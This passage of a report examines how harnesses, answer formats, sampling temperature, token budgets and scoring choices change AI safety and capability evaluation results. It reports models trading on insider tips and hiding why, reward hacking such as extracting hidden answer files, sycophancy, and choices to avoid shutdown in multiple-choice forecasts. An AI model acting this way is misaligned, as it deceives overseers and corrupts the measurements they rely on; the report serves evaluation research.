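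Other comparisons make it unlikely that the extra calls or the extra reasoning caused the drop. Asking for step-by-step reasoning in a single call changed scores by −0.4 to +5.5 points on questions where map-reduce lowered them by 5.5 to 30. When three workers each received the whole question and another call combined their answers, the multiple-choice total was 772 out of 1,100, the same as in direct use.

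LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building such systems, has a map-reduce harness in which the workers also see the original question. In a small test on 50 BBQ questions, DeepSeek's score fell 4 points with LangChain's harness and 28 points with Gringras's. A result for "map-reduce" can therefore depend on a detail of the code that isn't clear from the name.

Someone who deployed the version without answer options would still get worse answers to these questions. DeepSeek chose a biased answer to 2.7% of the unanswerable BBQ questions in direct use and 28.9% under map-reduce. But these results are weak evidence that the harness made the models more biased or less truthful in general.

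### Multiple choice and open-ended questions

Researchers already knew that answer format affects tests of knowledge. Gringras cites earlier work in which reordering the options changed accuracy by 13 to 75%, and other work in which removing them lowered it by about 25 points. Two papers from 2024 examined format in safety tests. By Gringras's account, *Fake Alignment* found that models' safety results differed considerably depending on whether the same questions came with answer options. It attributed this to mismatched generalisation, meaning that safety training carries over to one kind of question better than to another. *SafetyBench* found that models' multiple-choice safety scores correlate with the safety of the text they generate. These findings are compatible, because if every model scored 15 points lower on multiple choice, scores in the two formats would still correlate perfectly.

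The options can also reveal the correct answer. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) warned that the multiple-choice versions of their TruthfulQA benchmark could inflate scores. They now recommend a version with two options, because a model can sometimes find the right answer among several by picking the odd one out.

After seeing the map-reduce results, Gringras tested the effect of format directly, using 220 questions and five of the models (all but Gemini). Each model answered every question twice in each format, once in direct use and once with three workers that received the whole question. The table combines the results from direct use and the three-worker setup. Gringras included MMLU, a general-knowledge test, as another control.

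| Benchmark | Questions | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Factual recall | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

On all three safety benchmarks, the models scored higher without answer options. On MMLU they scored lower, perhaps because recognising a right answer is easier than producing one. But part of the drop came from questions that don't work without their options. In direct use, excluding three whose wording referred to the options reduced the drop from 8.8 points to 6.0.

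The main weakness of this experiment is that the scoring changed along with the format. A program read the multiple-choice answers, and a judge graded the open-ended ones. A lenient judge could produce a higher open-ended score even if the models behaved the same way. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* argued against this because a lenient judge would also have raised the scores on factual recall and MMLU. That doesn't rule out leniency, because the judge had a separate scoring guide for each benchmark and could have been lenient on only some of them. An audit of 30 open-ended BBQ answers found no lenient scores, but a Claude Opus 4.6 agent did the audit and no human checked it. The October version therefore treats the 5 to 20 points as a difference between two whole test procedures.

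The BBQ result also changed considerably between versions of the paper. In March, the multiple-choice score was 83.0%, 16.2 points below the open-ended score of 99.2%. By October, the multiple-choice score had risen to 94.3% while the open-ended score was unchanged, which cut the gap to 4.9 points. The multiple-choice score on the 28 questions whose passages contain the answer was 91.1% in both versions, so the whole change must have come from the 32 unanswerable questions, where the score rose from about 76% to about 97%. The March version attributed most of the gap to multiple choice discouraging models from answering that the passage doesn't settle the question. With the October figures, the unanswerable questions account for only 21% of the gap.

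Even a 5-point gap matters on BBQ because the models' scores are so close together. They ranged from 90.0% to 96.7% in multiple choice and from 97.5% to 100% in open-ended form. Published scores often come from only one format. For example, HELM Safety, a public leaderboard run by Stanford researchers, ran BBQ as forced multiple choice, according to AIMS's *BBQ*, a Stanford page that analyses the leaderboard's results.

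The format experiment also complicates the explanation of map-reduce, which lowered BBQ and TruthfulQA scores even though removing the answer options raised them. One difference is that the judge graded the open-ended answers as the models wrote them, while map-reduce had to turn the workers' answers back into a choice between the original options. Errors could enter at that step, or earlier, if the model split the question into parts that didn't add up to the original. The data don't show how much each step contributed.

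### Opposite effects on sycophancy

On average, map-reduce barely changed the sycophancy score, the percentage of answers that resisted the user's opinion, which went from 33.8% to 34.2%. But Claude Opus 4.6 fell 16.8 points, from 49.0% to 32.2%, and Llama 4 rose 18.8 points, from 11.0% to 29.8%, with both answering the same 500 questions. DeepSeek fell 4.2 points, while GPT-5.2 and Mistral rose 3.3 and 1.2.

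Gringras looked for a cause in the sub-questions. In about half of the cases, Opus wrote at least one sub-question that mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions. It resisted the user's view in 18.7% of those cases and in 46.0% of the rest, the latter being close to its score in direct use. Llama mentioned such details in about a quarter of cases. It resisted the user's view in 12.4% of those, about as rarely as in direct use, and in 35.8% of the rest.

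So Llama may have improved because its workers often didn't know what the user wanted to hear, while Opus kept passing that information on. But Gringras made this comparison after seeing the results, and the questions in the two groups may differ in other ways. The last call also included the user's full description in every case.

The answer format also affected some models' scores on the sycophancy questions more than others. Without answer options, Opus's score rose from 42.1% to 75.0% and Mistral's from 22.1% to 53.6%, but GPT-5.2's rose only from 57.1% to 60.0%. GPT-5.2 did better than Opus in multiple choice but worse in the open-ended version. This comparison used only 70 questions, and on the full set of 500, Opus was already ahead in multiple choice. The large differences between models are still a reason not to apply the same format correction to all of them.

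### Errors introduced by the scoring

An early version of the study scored the XSTest/OR-Bench answers by searching for typical refusal phrases. Gringras later returned to the judge specified in the registered plan and compared the two methods. They agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Gemini 3 Flash and a second judge, Opus 4.6, agreed much better, with a kappa of 0.86 on a sample of the answers.

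Scoring with a judge instead of keywords changed four of five exploratory findings. The keyword scorer found that 160 of 407 map-reduce runs leaked harmful information in a worker's answer, but the judge found such leaks in only 18. DeepSeek's handling of borderline requests got 14.2 points worse with keywords but 3.6 points better with the judge. A 28.6-point fall in a measure of agreement disappeared with the judge. The keyword scores divided the models into three types of safety behaviour, but the judge's scores supported this division only for clear-cut requests. The fifth finding, that map-reduce reduced unnecessary refusals, held with both scorers, with a reduction of 15.3 points with keywords and 13.7 with the judge.

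Long answers caused many of the scoring errors. A model that refuses at length may explain the topic while refusing, and a keyword scorer can mistake the explanation for partial compliance. Because harnesses tend to produce longer answers, these errors can make it look as if the harness made the model more compliant.

Extracting the letter from a multiple-choice answer can also go wrong. In a side test of commercial harnesses, the program looked for a single capital letter and sometimes took the "I" in "I can determine that..." as the answer. This created a 48-point gap between two harnesses, which shrank to 15 points after Gringras fixed the bug. In the same test, the software left the answer options out of the BBQ prompts, so no model ever chose "unknown", which looked like a dramatic increase in bias. Gringras found both errors by reading the prompts and answers, after the statistical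 checks had failed to reveal them.

Gringras counted multiple-choice answers with no readable choice as unsafe, reasoning that a user would not have received a usable answer. Under map-reduce, 5.7% of Opus's multiple-choice answers were of this kind. Its score on those benchmarks fell by 14.7 points with these answers included and by 10.7 points without them.

### A single safety score

Gringras also asked how much of the variation in the results came from each part of the test. Every answer counts as 1 if it is safe and 0 if not. The share of variance explained by a factor is

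variance of the averages for that factor / total variance of the answers

The benchmark explained 15.1% of the variance and the harness 0.5%, a ratio of about 33 to one. Most of the rest was variation between individual questions and answers.

The choice of harness can matter even though it explains only 0.5% of the variance. About 74% of all answers were safe, so the total variance is 0.74 × 0.26, or about 0.19. Three of the four harness averages are nearly equal and one is about 7 points lower, which gives them a variance of about 0.0009, or 0.5% of the total. A harness can therefore cause one extra failure in every 14 questions and still explain almost none of the variance. Averaging across models and benchmarks also hides effects in opposite directions, and DeepSeek's TruthfulQA score varied by 47.5 points between harnesses. The benchmark's large share of the variance is partly expected,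 since in direct use the models passed 91% of the BBQ questions and only 34% of the sycophancy questions.

A separate calculation concerns whether it makes sense to average the benchmarks into one safety score for each model. If a developer ranked models by such an average, would a different selection of benchmarks and harnesses give a similar ranking? The generalizability coefficient, a measure from educational testing, addresses this:

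G = V(models) / [V(models) + V(error)]

V(models) is the variance of the models' true average scores. V(error) is the variance that arises because different models do relatively better on different benchmarks and harnesses, and the test contains only a few of each. The models would keep mostly the same ranking on a new selection of benchmarks and harnesses if the coefficient is near 1, but not if it is near 0.

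Gringras estimates G at 0.251. V(models) was about 0.00069, which means a model typically differs from the average by 2.6 points. For G to be 0.251, the typical error must be about 4.5 points, which is larger than the differences the score is supposed to measure. Most of this error comes from different models doing well on different benchmarks.

The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879, partly because it covers only five models. Gemini was left out because the sycophancy answers labeled Gemini 3 Pro had come from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The March version, which still included those answers, gave a coefficient of 0.000, and *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* concluded that no combined score from these data had any reliability. The October data don't support a claim that strong. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raises the estimate to 0.58, and a method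 that keeps Gemini by allowing for missing answers gives 0.37.

These data therefore can't show whether an average of the four benchmarks is nearly useless or quite reliable, which is reason enough not to base a deployment decision on that average. A larger test would help, but perhaps not much. Gringras projects that the coefficient would reach only about 0.51 even with twelve benchmarks and eight harnesses.

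## Refusal tests run once at one sampling setting

A refusal test can give a different result on the next run even if the question, answer format and harness stay the same, because the model draws its words at random. Many refusal benchmarks send each prompt once, often at temperature 0, and score that one answer. Applications often run the same models at higher temperatures, and their users send similar requests many times.

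Suppose a model's first token after a harmful request either opens a refusal or opens a helpful answer, and that the refusal token scores 3 points higher. Then

chance of starting to comply = 1 / (1 + e^(3/T))

At temperature 0 the model always refuses. The chance that it starts with the helpful opening is 0.2% at a temperature of 0.5, 4.7% at 1 and 18% at 2. A single answer at temperature 0 shows which opening scores highest, but not by how much. If the helpful opening scored higher, the model would always comply at temperature 0, and raising the temperature would make it refuse more often.

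Real refusals depend heavily on the first few words. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) found that 87 of 91 refusals by Qwen2.5-7B at temperature 0 opened with the same few words of apology. At temperature 2, 43% of its answers to prompts it had refused departed from that opening within four tokens, though about half of those still used other refusal wording.

### Twenty answers to each prompt

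Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests from two public benchmarks, without jailbreaks, to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt at four temperatures with five seeds each, which gave 20 answers per prompt and 70,080 in total. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Larsen then calculated a stability index for each prompt:

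stability index = answers with the most common label / all answers

For example, one request for a copyrighted passage produced 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 compliant ones, so its index is 10/20, or 0.5. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its index is below 0.8.

Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of prompts changed label at least once in 20 answers, and 7 to 12% were unstable. On average, 24.9% changed label, or 11.4% if partial answers count as refusals. So for more than half of the prompts that changed label, the model only moved between refusing and answering partially.

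The next table separates the effect of the seed from that of the temperature. It gives the percentage of prompts whose label changed among the five answers at a single temperature.

| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 23.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2 | 15.4 | 20.1 | 22.8 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 18.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 12.6 |

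For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also checked how often a single answer's label matched the most common label among the five answers at the same temperature. It matched 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.0. Using three answers instead of one raised agreement at 1.0 to 94.8%. These figures are slightly inflated because the sampled answers are among the five that determine the most common label. The 98.7% means that another run at temperature 0 would probably give the same label, but it doesn't measure how the model behaves at 1.0.

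Larsen concludes that testers using different seeds could reach contradictory results about the same model. This is more of a risk for individual prompts than for the overall score. Even if the model were equally likely to refuse or comply on a quarter of the 876 prompts, the seed would typically move the overall refusal rate by only about 0.8 percentage points. One run can therefore estimate the average refusal rate at its own temperature fairly well, but it is a poor guide to which requests the model will sometimes answer.

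Someone who wants a harmful answer can ask again after a refusal. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model, at least one of the 20 answers complied, and in the median case among those 454, a user would need about two tries. But 20 answers will usually miss a failure that happens once in a thousand tries, so this calculation mostly covers requests that the models complied with often.

### Copyright requests and incoherent answers

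Much of the instability came from requests about copyright. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and found 112 copyright requests, such as requests to reproduce a passage from a book. Of these, 89.3% were unstable, compared with 22% of hacking prompts and none of the 15 about self-harm. The models complied with 45.9% of the copyright requests, perhaps because their training gave them no clear rule for them.

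The exact contribution of copyright is uncertain because the percentages for copyright, hacking and misinformation work out to about 132 unstable prompts, more than the 125 Larsen counts in the whole set for Llama 3.1 8B. But copyright differs so much from the other categories that a benchmark with fewer copyright requests would probably look considerably more stable.

The compliance rate was lowest (3.0%) at temperature 1.0, although labels were least stable there on average. Larsen suggests that some answers at this temperature were too incoherent to help anyone. A test that only counted compliant answers would record the lower rate as an improvement in safety.

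The explanation is plausible because Larsen's software could draw any token in the vocabulary, however unlikely. Many models' default settings exclude the least likely tokens. Even with such a cutoff, Howard and colleagues' software classified 70.5% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers as incoherent at temperature 1.5, and nearly all at 2.0. Neither figure shows how common the problem was at 1.0.

### Different answers at temperature 0

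In theory, the seed makes no difference at temperature 0. In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explained why answers still vary. Computers round numbers after each addition, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

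A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the same prompt can receive slightly different token scores at different times. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one scores highest, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token.

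Larsen compared the texts directly. At temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical answers to 73.4% of prompts, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. Most differences in wording did not change the label.

Some label changes came from the judge, which ran at its default temperature. In 9 of the 154 cases where Qwen 2.5's five answers were identical, the judge still gave them different labels. For Llama, this happened in only 1 of 643 such cases. Qwen 2.5's 9 cases make up a ninth of its 81 label changes at temperature 0. The judge's share could be higher, because it may also have labeled slightly different answers inconsistently.

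### Newer and somewhat larger models

Howard and colleagues tested seven models with up to 27 billion parameters, including some from 2026. They took the prompts that each model refused at temperature 0 and sampled ten more answers at higher temperatures. At temperature 1.0, between 3% and 17% of these prompts received at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal. At 2.0, the range was 15% to 38%.

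Model size made no consistent difference. The largest model, Qwen3.8-27B, gave such an answer to 14% of its refused prompts at temperature 1.0, while the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 did so for 11%. Some of the prompts were harmless, so answering those corrects a mistaken refusal.

Howard and colleagues also built a way to preserve temperature 0 refusals at higher temperatures. Their software begins an answer at temperature 0 and checks it against a list of typical refusal openings. If the answer keeps matching, the software finishes and returns it. Otherwise, it discards the text and draws a new answer at the chosen temperature. At temperature 2.0, this raised the average share of refusals that survived from 91.9% to 98.3% and added only 2 to 4% to the typical response time for other requests. The method does not protect against harmful requests that the model already answers at temperature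 0.

### Failures too rare for a small test

If a model fails on a request with probability p, the number of independent answers needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If a model fails 5% of the time, a tester needs 59 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. With five answers, as in each of Larsen's temperature settings, the tester would see no failure 77% of the time. If the failure rate is 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 answers. A test with 1,000 answers would show no failure about 90% of the time, yet a million uses would produce around 100 failures. As a rule of thumb, n answers without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3/n, so after 1,000 such answers, a million uses could still produce up to about 3,000 failures.

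Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured rare failures by sampling repeatedly. They sent 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five open-weight models. Each model gave one answer per request at temperature 0 and 10,000 at temperature 1.0. The table shows the percentage of requests with at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One answer, T = 0 | 10,000 answers, T = 1.0 |
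|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

With so many answers, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would find at least one "harmful" answer to 63% of requests even if the model never failed. Olmo's much lower figure suggests that the judge did better, at least on Olmo's answers. But the right-hand column may still overstate how many requests have a real chance of producing harm.

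### Estimating and forecasting rare failures

Drawing 10,000 answers to every request is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduced the number with importance sampling, an established statistical method for rare events. They made an altered copy of each model by adding a direction to its activations that weakens refusal. They drew k answers from the copy and gave each harmful answer a weight to correct for the alteration:

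estimated failure rate = (1/k) × sum over harmful answers of (probability in the original model / probability in the altered model)

Suppose that half of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and that the altered model is 5,000 times as likely as the original to give each harmful answer. The estimated rate of harmful answers from the original model is then 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling 500 answers from the original would most likely have produced no harmful ones.

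The estimates generally matched the brute-force results but required only a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial models. An estimate may be too low if the original model sometimes fails in a way that the altered copy rarely does.

Jones and colleagues, whose forecasts extend a small test to many more requests, looked at how the failure probability of the worst request grows as the number of requests increases. Their method assumes that, for large n, it follows a power law:

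−log(p of the worst request among n) = C × n^(−k)

Suppose the worst of 100 requests fails once in a million tries (10^-6), and the worst of 1,000 fails once in 10,000 (10^-4). With ten times as many requests, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the same pattern continues, it falls to 2.67 for 10,000 requests, a failure rate of about 0.2%, and to 1.78 for 100,000, a rate of about 1.7%. So the results of a test in which every request looks safe can still be used to predict that a larger set will contain a request that fails fairly often.

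Jones and colleagues fitted this curve to the ten highest failure probabilities in each test set, so the forecasts are sensitive to which requests are in the set. The forecasts underestimated the worst request's risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the requests. For most of the misuse tests, they calculated the probability of one particular harmful text, because repeated sampling would have taken too much compute. That probability understates the risk, because a model can word the same dangerous instructions in many other ways.

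They also tried the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a commercial model, using thousands of system prompts for different jobs and personalities. They forecast the highest probability, across these prompts, that the model would choose an option such as avoiding shutdown. The forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, but the test used only multiple-choice questions.

Angell and colleagues combined the two ideas. They estimated failure rates for 30% of a set of 7,725 requests and used those rates to forecast the worst risks among the rest, with good results. But the set consisted of 25 rewordings each of 309 requests, and a random split puts versions of the same request in both parts. Forecasting would probably be harder for requests on new subjects.

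The rewordings greatly changed the chance of a harmful answer, although another model had written them simply as paraphrases. When asked about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated chance of about 1 in 8 million of giving a harmful answer. For the worst of the 25 rewordings, the chance was 28%. Sampling the original question more times would make the estimate for that wording more precise but would not measure the risk for the other wordings.

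### An insider-trading scenario in different words

In November 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn published a scenario in which a language model works as a trading agent for a struggling company and receives an insider tip. In their tests, GPT-4 often traded on the tip and then hid the reason. Researchers at the Aithos Foundation, which studies the reliability of AI decisions, have since used the scenario to examine how much this result depends on the test conditions.

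In *Low Temperature Evaluations*, Henselmans and Prinzhorn (2025) ran an insider-trading test on six models at different temperatures. DeepSeek illegally traded on the tip in about 3% of runs at temperature 0 and about 50% at 0.5. Qwen's rate rose from about 3% to 25%. Mistral's rate was high at temperature 0 and fell as the temperature rose, as one would expect if trading on the tip was its most likely choice. The Claude and GPT models almost never traded on the tip at any temperature.

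At temperature 0, a perfectly repeatable model would score either 0% or 100% on a single prompt. DeepSeek's 3% therefore reflects the kind of leftover variation Thinking Machines described, and is a poor measure of how close the model was to making the other choice.

In a follow-up, *Minor wording changes produce major shifts in AI behavior* (2025), Henselmans and Prinzhorn kept the temperature at 0.7 and tested 36 variations of the text. They ran each variation 300 times on seven models, including some much larger than Larsen's, such as Qwen3-235B. Changing only the company's name from "Meridian Partners" to "Phoenix Asset Management" raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate from 43.0% to 88.3%. With 300 runs, the margin of error is about 4 to 6 points, so chance can't explain the difference.

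Across all the variations, three models each had a lowest rate of 0% and a highest rate between 70% and 88%. Some of the full rewrites may have changed the temptation as well as the wording. One replaced "will skyrocket" with "should jump significantly" in the stock tip. Changes to the company names are cleaner evidence, because the names have no bearing on the decision.

Claude Sonnet 4 and the two GPT models refused every time. That is reassuring for this scenario, but even 10,800 refusals in a row would be consistent with an average failure rate as high as about 1 in 3,600 across these wordings.

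Henselmans and Libert (2026) then tested whether the published wording had a special effect in *Published Safety Prompts May Create Evaluation Blind Spots*. They wrote 200 versions of the scenario, 50 in each of four length groups, and ran each version 100 times. Aithos Foundation's *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, a longer account of the study, reports that Llama 3.3 traded on the tip in more than 85% of runs with the original text and almost never with much shorter versions. Qwen 3 did so in about 31% of runs with the original, but rarely with much shorter or much longer versions. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every version.

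Henselmans and Libert suggest that Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3 may have seen the published scenario in training and learned to imitate its misconduct, but their results don't establish this. Qwen 3 did about as badly on new versions of similar length as on the original, which suggests that length or structure mattered more than the exact words. The much shorter versions may also have lost some of the pressure to misbehave.

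Several older models, including Claude Haiku 3, also did worst on the original and versions of similar length, even though their training data ended before the original was published. Scheurer and colleagues designed the scenario to put a model under pressure, so it may simply produce misconduct unusually often. Training one copy of a model with the published scenario in its data and another without it would separate these explanations.

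## Dangerous-capability tests with a fixed budget and harness

A developer can also use a capability test to argue that a model is safe because it cannot do something dangerous, such as break into a company's network on its own. If that is true, the model's willingness to help, which refusal tests measure, matters much less.

In November 2025, METR, a research non-profit that measures how much AI models can do on their own, judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk step up from earlier models. The risks it considered were that a model could automate AI research, or copy itself and operate outside human control. METR based its judgment partly on the length of task the model could handle. It estimated that the model would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 minutes to almost six hours.

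The argument that a model can't do X because it failed to do X in a test assumes that it would have done X if it could. The test measures the chance of success with one token budget and one harness, including its tools, but the safety claim is that this chance is negligible for every combination of budget and harness that a user or attacker could put together. A single success refutes that claim, while failures support it only for the conditions tested. A test of inability should therefore give the model conditions at least as favourable as any in deployment, whereas a refusal test should match deployment as closely as possible.

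Small samples are as much a problem here as in refusal tests. If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

### Larger token budgets

Testers limit an agent's tokens, steps or spending to keep tests affordable. These limits used to make little difference, because models got stuck early and wasted any extra tokens. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular found that this changed for models released around November 2025. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that recent models could productively use 10 to 50 times as many tokens as testers usually allow. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

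The success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget:

success rate = a + b × log2(B)

Each doubling of the token budget therefore adds about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That increase in budget is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. A tester who used only the smaller budget might place the model below a danger threshold that it would cross with the larger one.

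The effect was clearest on AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack. One range, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the range. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, with 100 million tokens for each attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

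According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance in AISI's range tests by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at 100 million, so the results are lower bounds on what the models can do. No model completed the whole attack in "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have suggested that none of them could.

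More attempts can't always replace a longer attempt. Ten attempts of 10 million tokens use as many tokens as one attempt of 100 million, but if the task takes 30 million, all ten will fail.

A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and these tend to matter most for a safety argument because a serious attack usually takes many steps. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the fewest tokens that any agent needed to solve a task with the time a skilled human would take, for 78 cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. The tokens needed rose roughly in proportion to human time, though with a lot of variation.

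As models improve, a token budget that was too small can become ample. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Mythos Preview solved all six of the tasks estimated at over eight hours, on every attempt, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt under that limit, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed it.

Extra tokens help on only some benchmarks. When AISI raised the token budget from 1 million to 10 million, performance on two software benchmarks improved by about 25%. But on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. A score that stops rising as the budget grows is better evidence of inability than a single low score, although a different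 harness might still raise it.

Some test conditions make an attack easier than it would be in reality. AISI's ranges have no active defenders and don't penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm. Completing "The Last Ones" shows that Mythos Preview can attack a small, weakly defended network once it has access, but AISI can't say whether the model could attack a well-defended one.

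### Harnesses that condense their own history

A larger budget helps only if the harness lets the model use it. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a long attack produces far more than that. Some harnesses use compaction, which replaces the earlier history with a shorter version that keeps what the task still requires. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 performed better on the company's own cyber ranges with compaction. A test without it would therefore have understated what the model could do on long tasks.

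AISI also used compaction in its 50-million-token tests, and says it can't precisely separate the harness's contribution to the gain from the model's. But older and newer models gained different amounts with the same type of harness, so the harness can't be the only cause.

A better harness may also make up for a weaker model. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (May 2026) cites an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model was just as good at finding vulnerabilities but needed a more elaborate harness. If that holds more widely, withholding the strongest model from attackers protects less than a comparison in a simple harness would suggest.

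A model can also fail a test because of a step that has little to do with the ability being tested. AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", tests attacks on industrial control systems. Mythos Preview failed to complete it at first, but because it got stuck in the ordinary office network, AISI warned that the result didn't necessarily show weakness at industrial attacks. A later version of the model completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. Both versions had the same name, so a reader could have taken the earlier failure as evidence about the later version.

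### Successes obtained through shortcuts

A test can also overstate what a model can do when an agent gets credit without doing the work, which is known as reward hacking. For example, the agent may exploit a bug in the scoring software or find a file containing the answer.

METR's results show how much it can matter. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it runs each model six times on each of more than a hundred software tasks and fits a curve to the results. The curve has roughly this form, where t is the time a human expert needs and h is the model's time horizon:

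chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the chance is 50%. The number β controls how quickly success falls off on longer tasks.

METR published its time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.4 in April 2026. According to OpenAI, the first results gave about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, and without them the estimate was about 6 hours. With β = 1, the correction lowers the predicted success rate on a 13-hour task from 50% to about 32%.

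Two months later, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in its ReAct harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
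|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

None of these treatments is clearly right. Counting a run as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which nobody knows if it never tried. Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do, although finding a way into hidden files is a skill that matters for some kinds of attack.

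METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI supplied those scores, so the conclusion rested partly on the developer's own measurements. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

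METR believes that the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks can also affect how often a model cheats. Two testers with the same tasks and budget could therefore get different estimates if only one of them told the model clearly which methods were off limits.

Even when a model doesn't cheat, a test can support the argument that it lacks a capability only if it fails a good part of the test. In May 2026, METR added a warning that its task suite could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Harder tasks are expensive to build. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars.

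### Three claims and three kinds of harness

In May 2026, OpenAI proposed that testers choose the harness according to the claim they want to support.

| Claim | Harness and budget | Risk with the wrong setup |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: the system can do tasks of this kind | The strongest credible setup that a capable user would reasonably use | The result understates what the system can do |
| Comparison: one system does better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a set of harnesses chosen in advance | A difference in setup looks like a difference between systems |
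| Safeguard strength: the protections withstand a given kind of attacker | The strongest credible attack by that attacker, within a defined budget | A weak attack understates the danger, and an unrealistic budget can overstate it |

Inability arguments are claims about capability, namely that a model lacks it, so this scheme requires the strongest credible setup. OpenAI says testers should report a lower bound if performance is still improving at the largest budget. It also recommends looking at the expected cost of a success, since a low success rate can still be dangerous if attempts are cheap. In AISI's tests with 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average. At that price, a 5% success rate would mean a cost of about $200 per success.

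For a given model and task, the cost per success first falls and then rises as the budget grows, because almost nothing succeeds on a very small budget and much of a very large one is spent on attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular found this pattern on their difficult tasks. The lowest point is useful for estimating what an attack would cost, but it doesn't mark the limit of the model's ability, because some tasks may be solvable only with a larger budget.

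A standard harness makes results comparable. If one model has compaction and another does not, nobody can tell how much of the difference in their results comes from the models themselves. AISI uses a simple harness and a limit of 2.5 million tokens to track progress on its shorter cyber tasks, and says that this understates what the models can do. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. METR also keeps to a small set of harnesses, and it retested models when it changed its test software.

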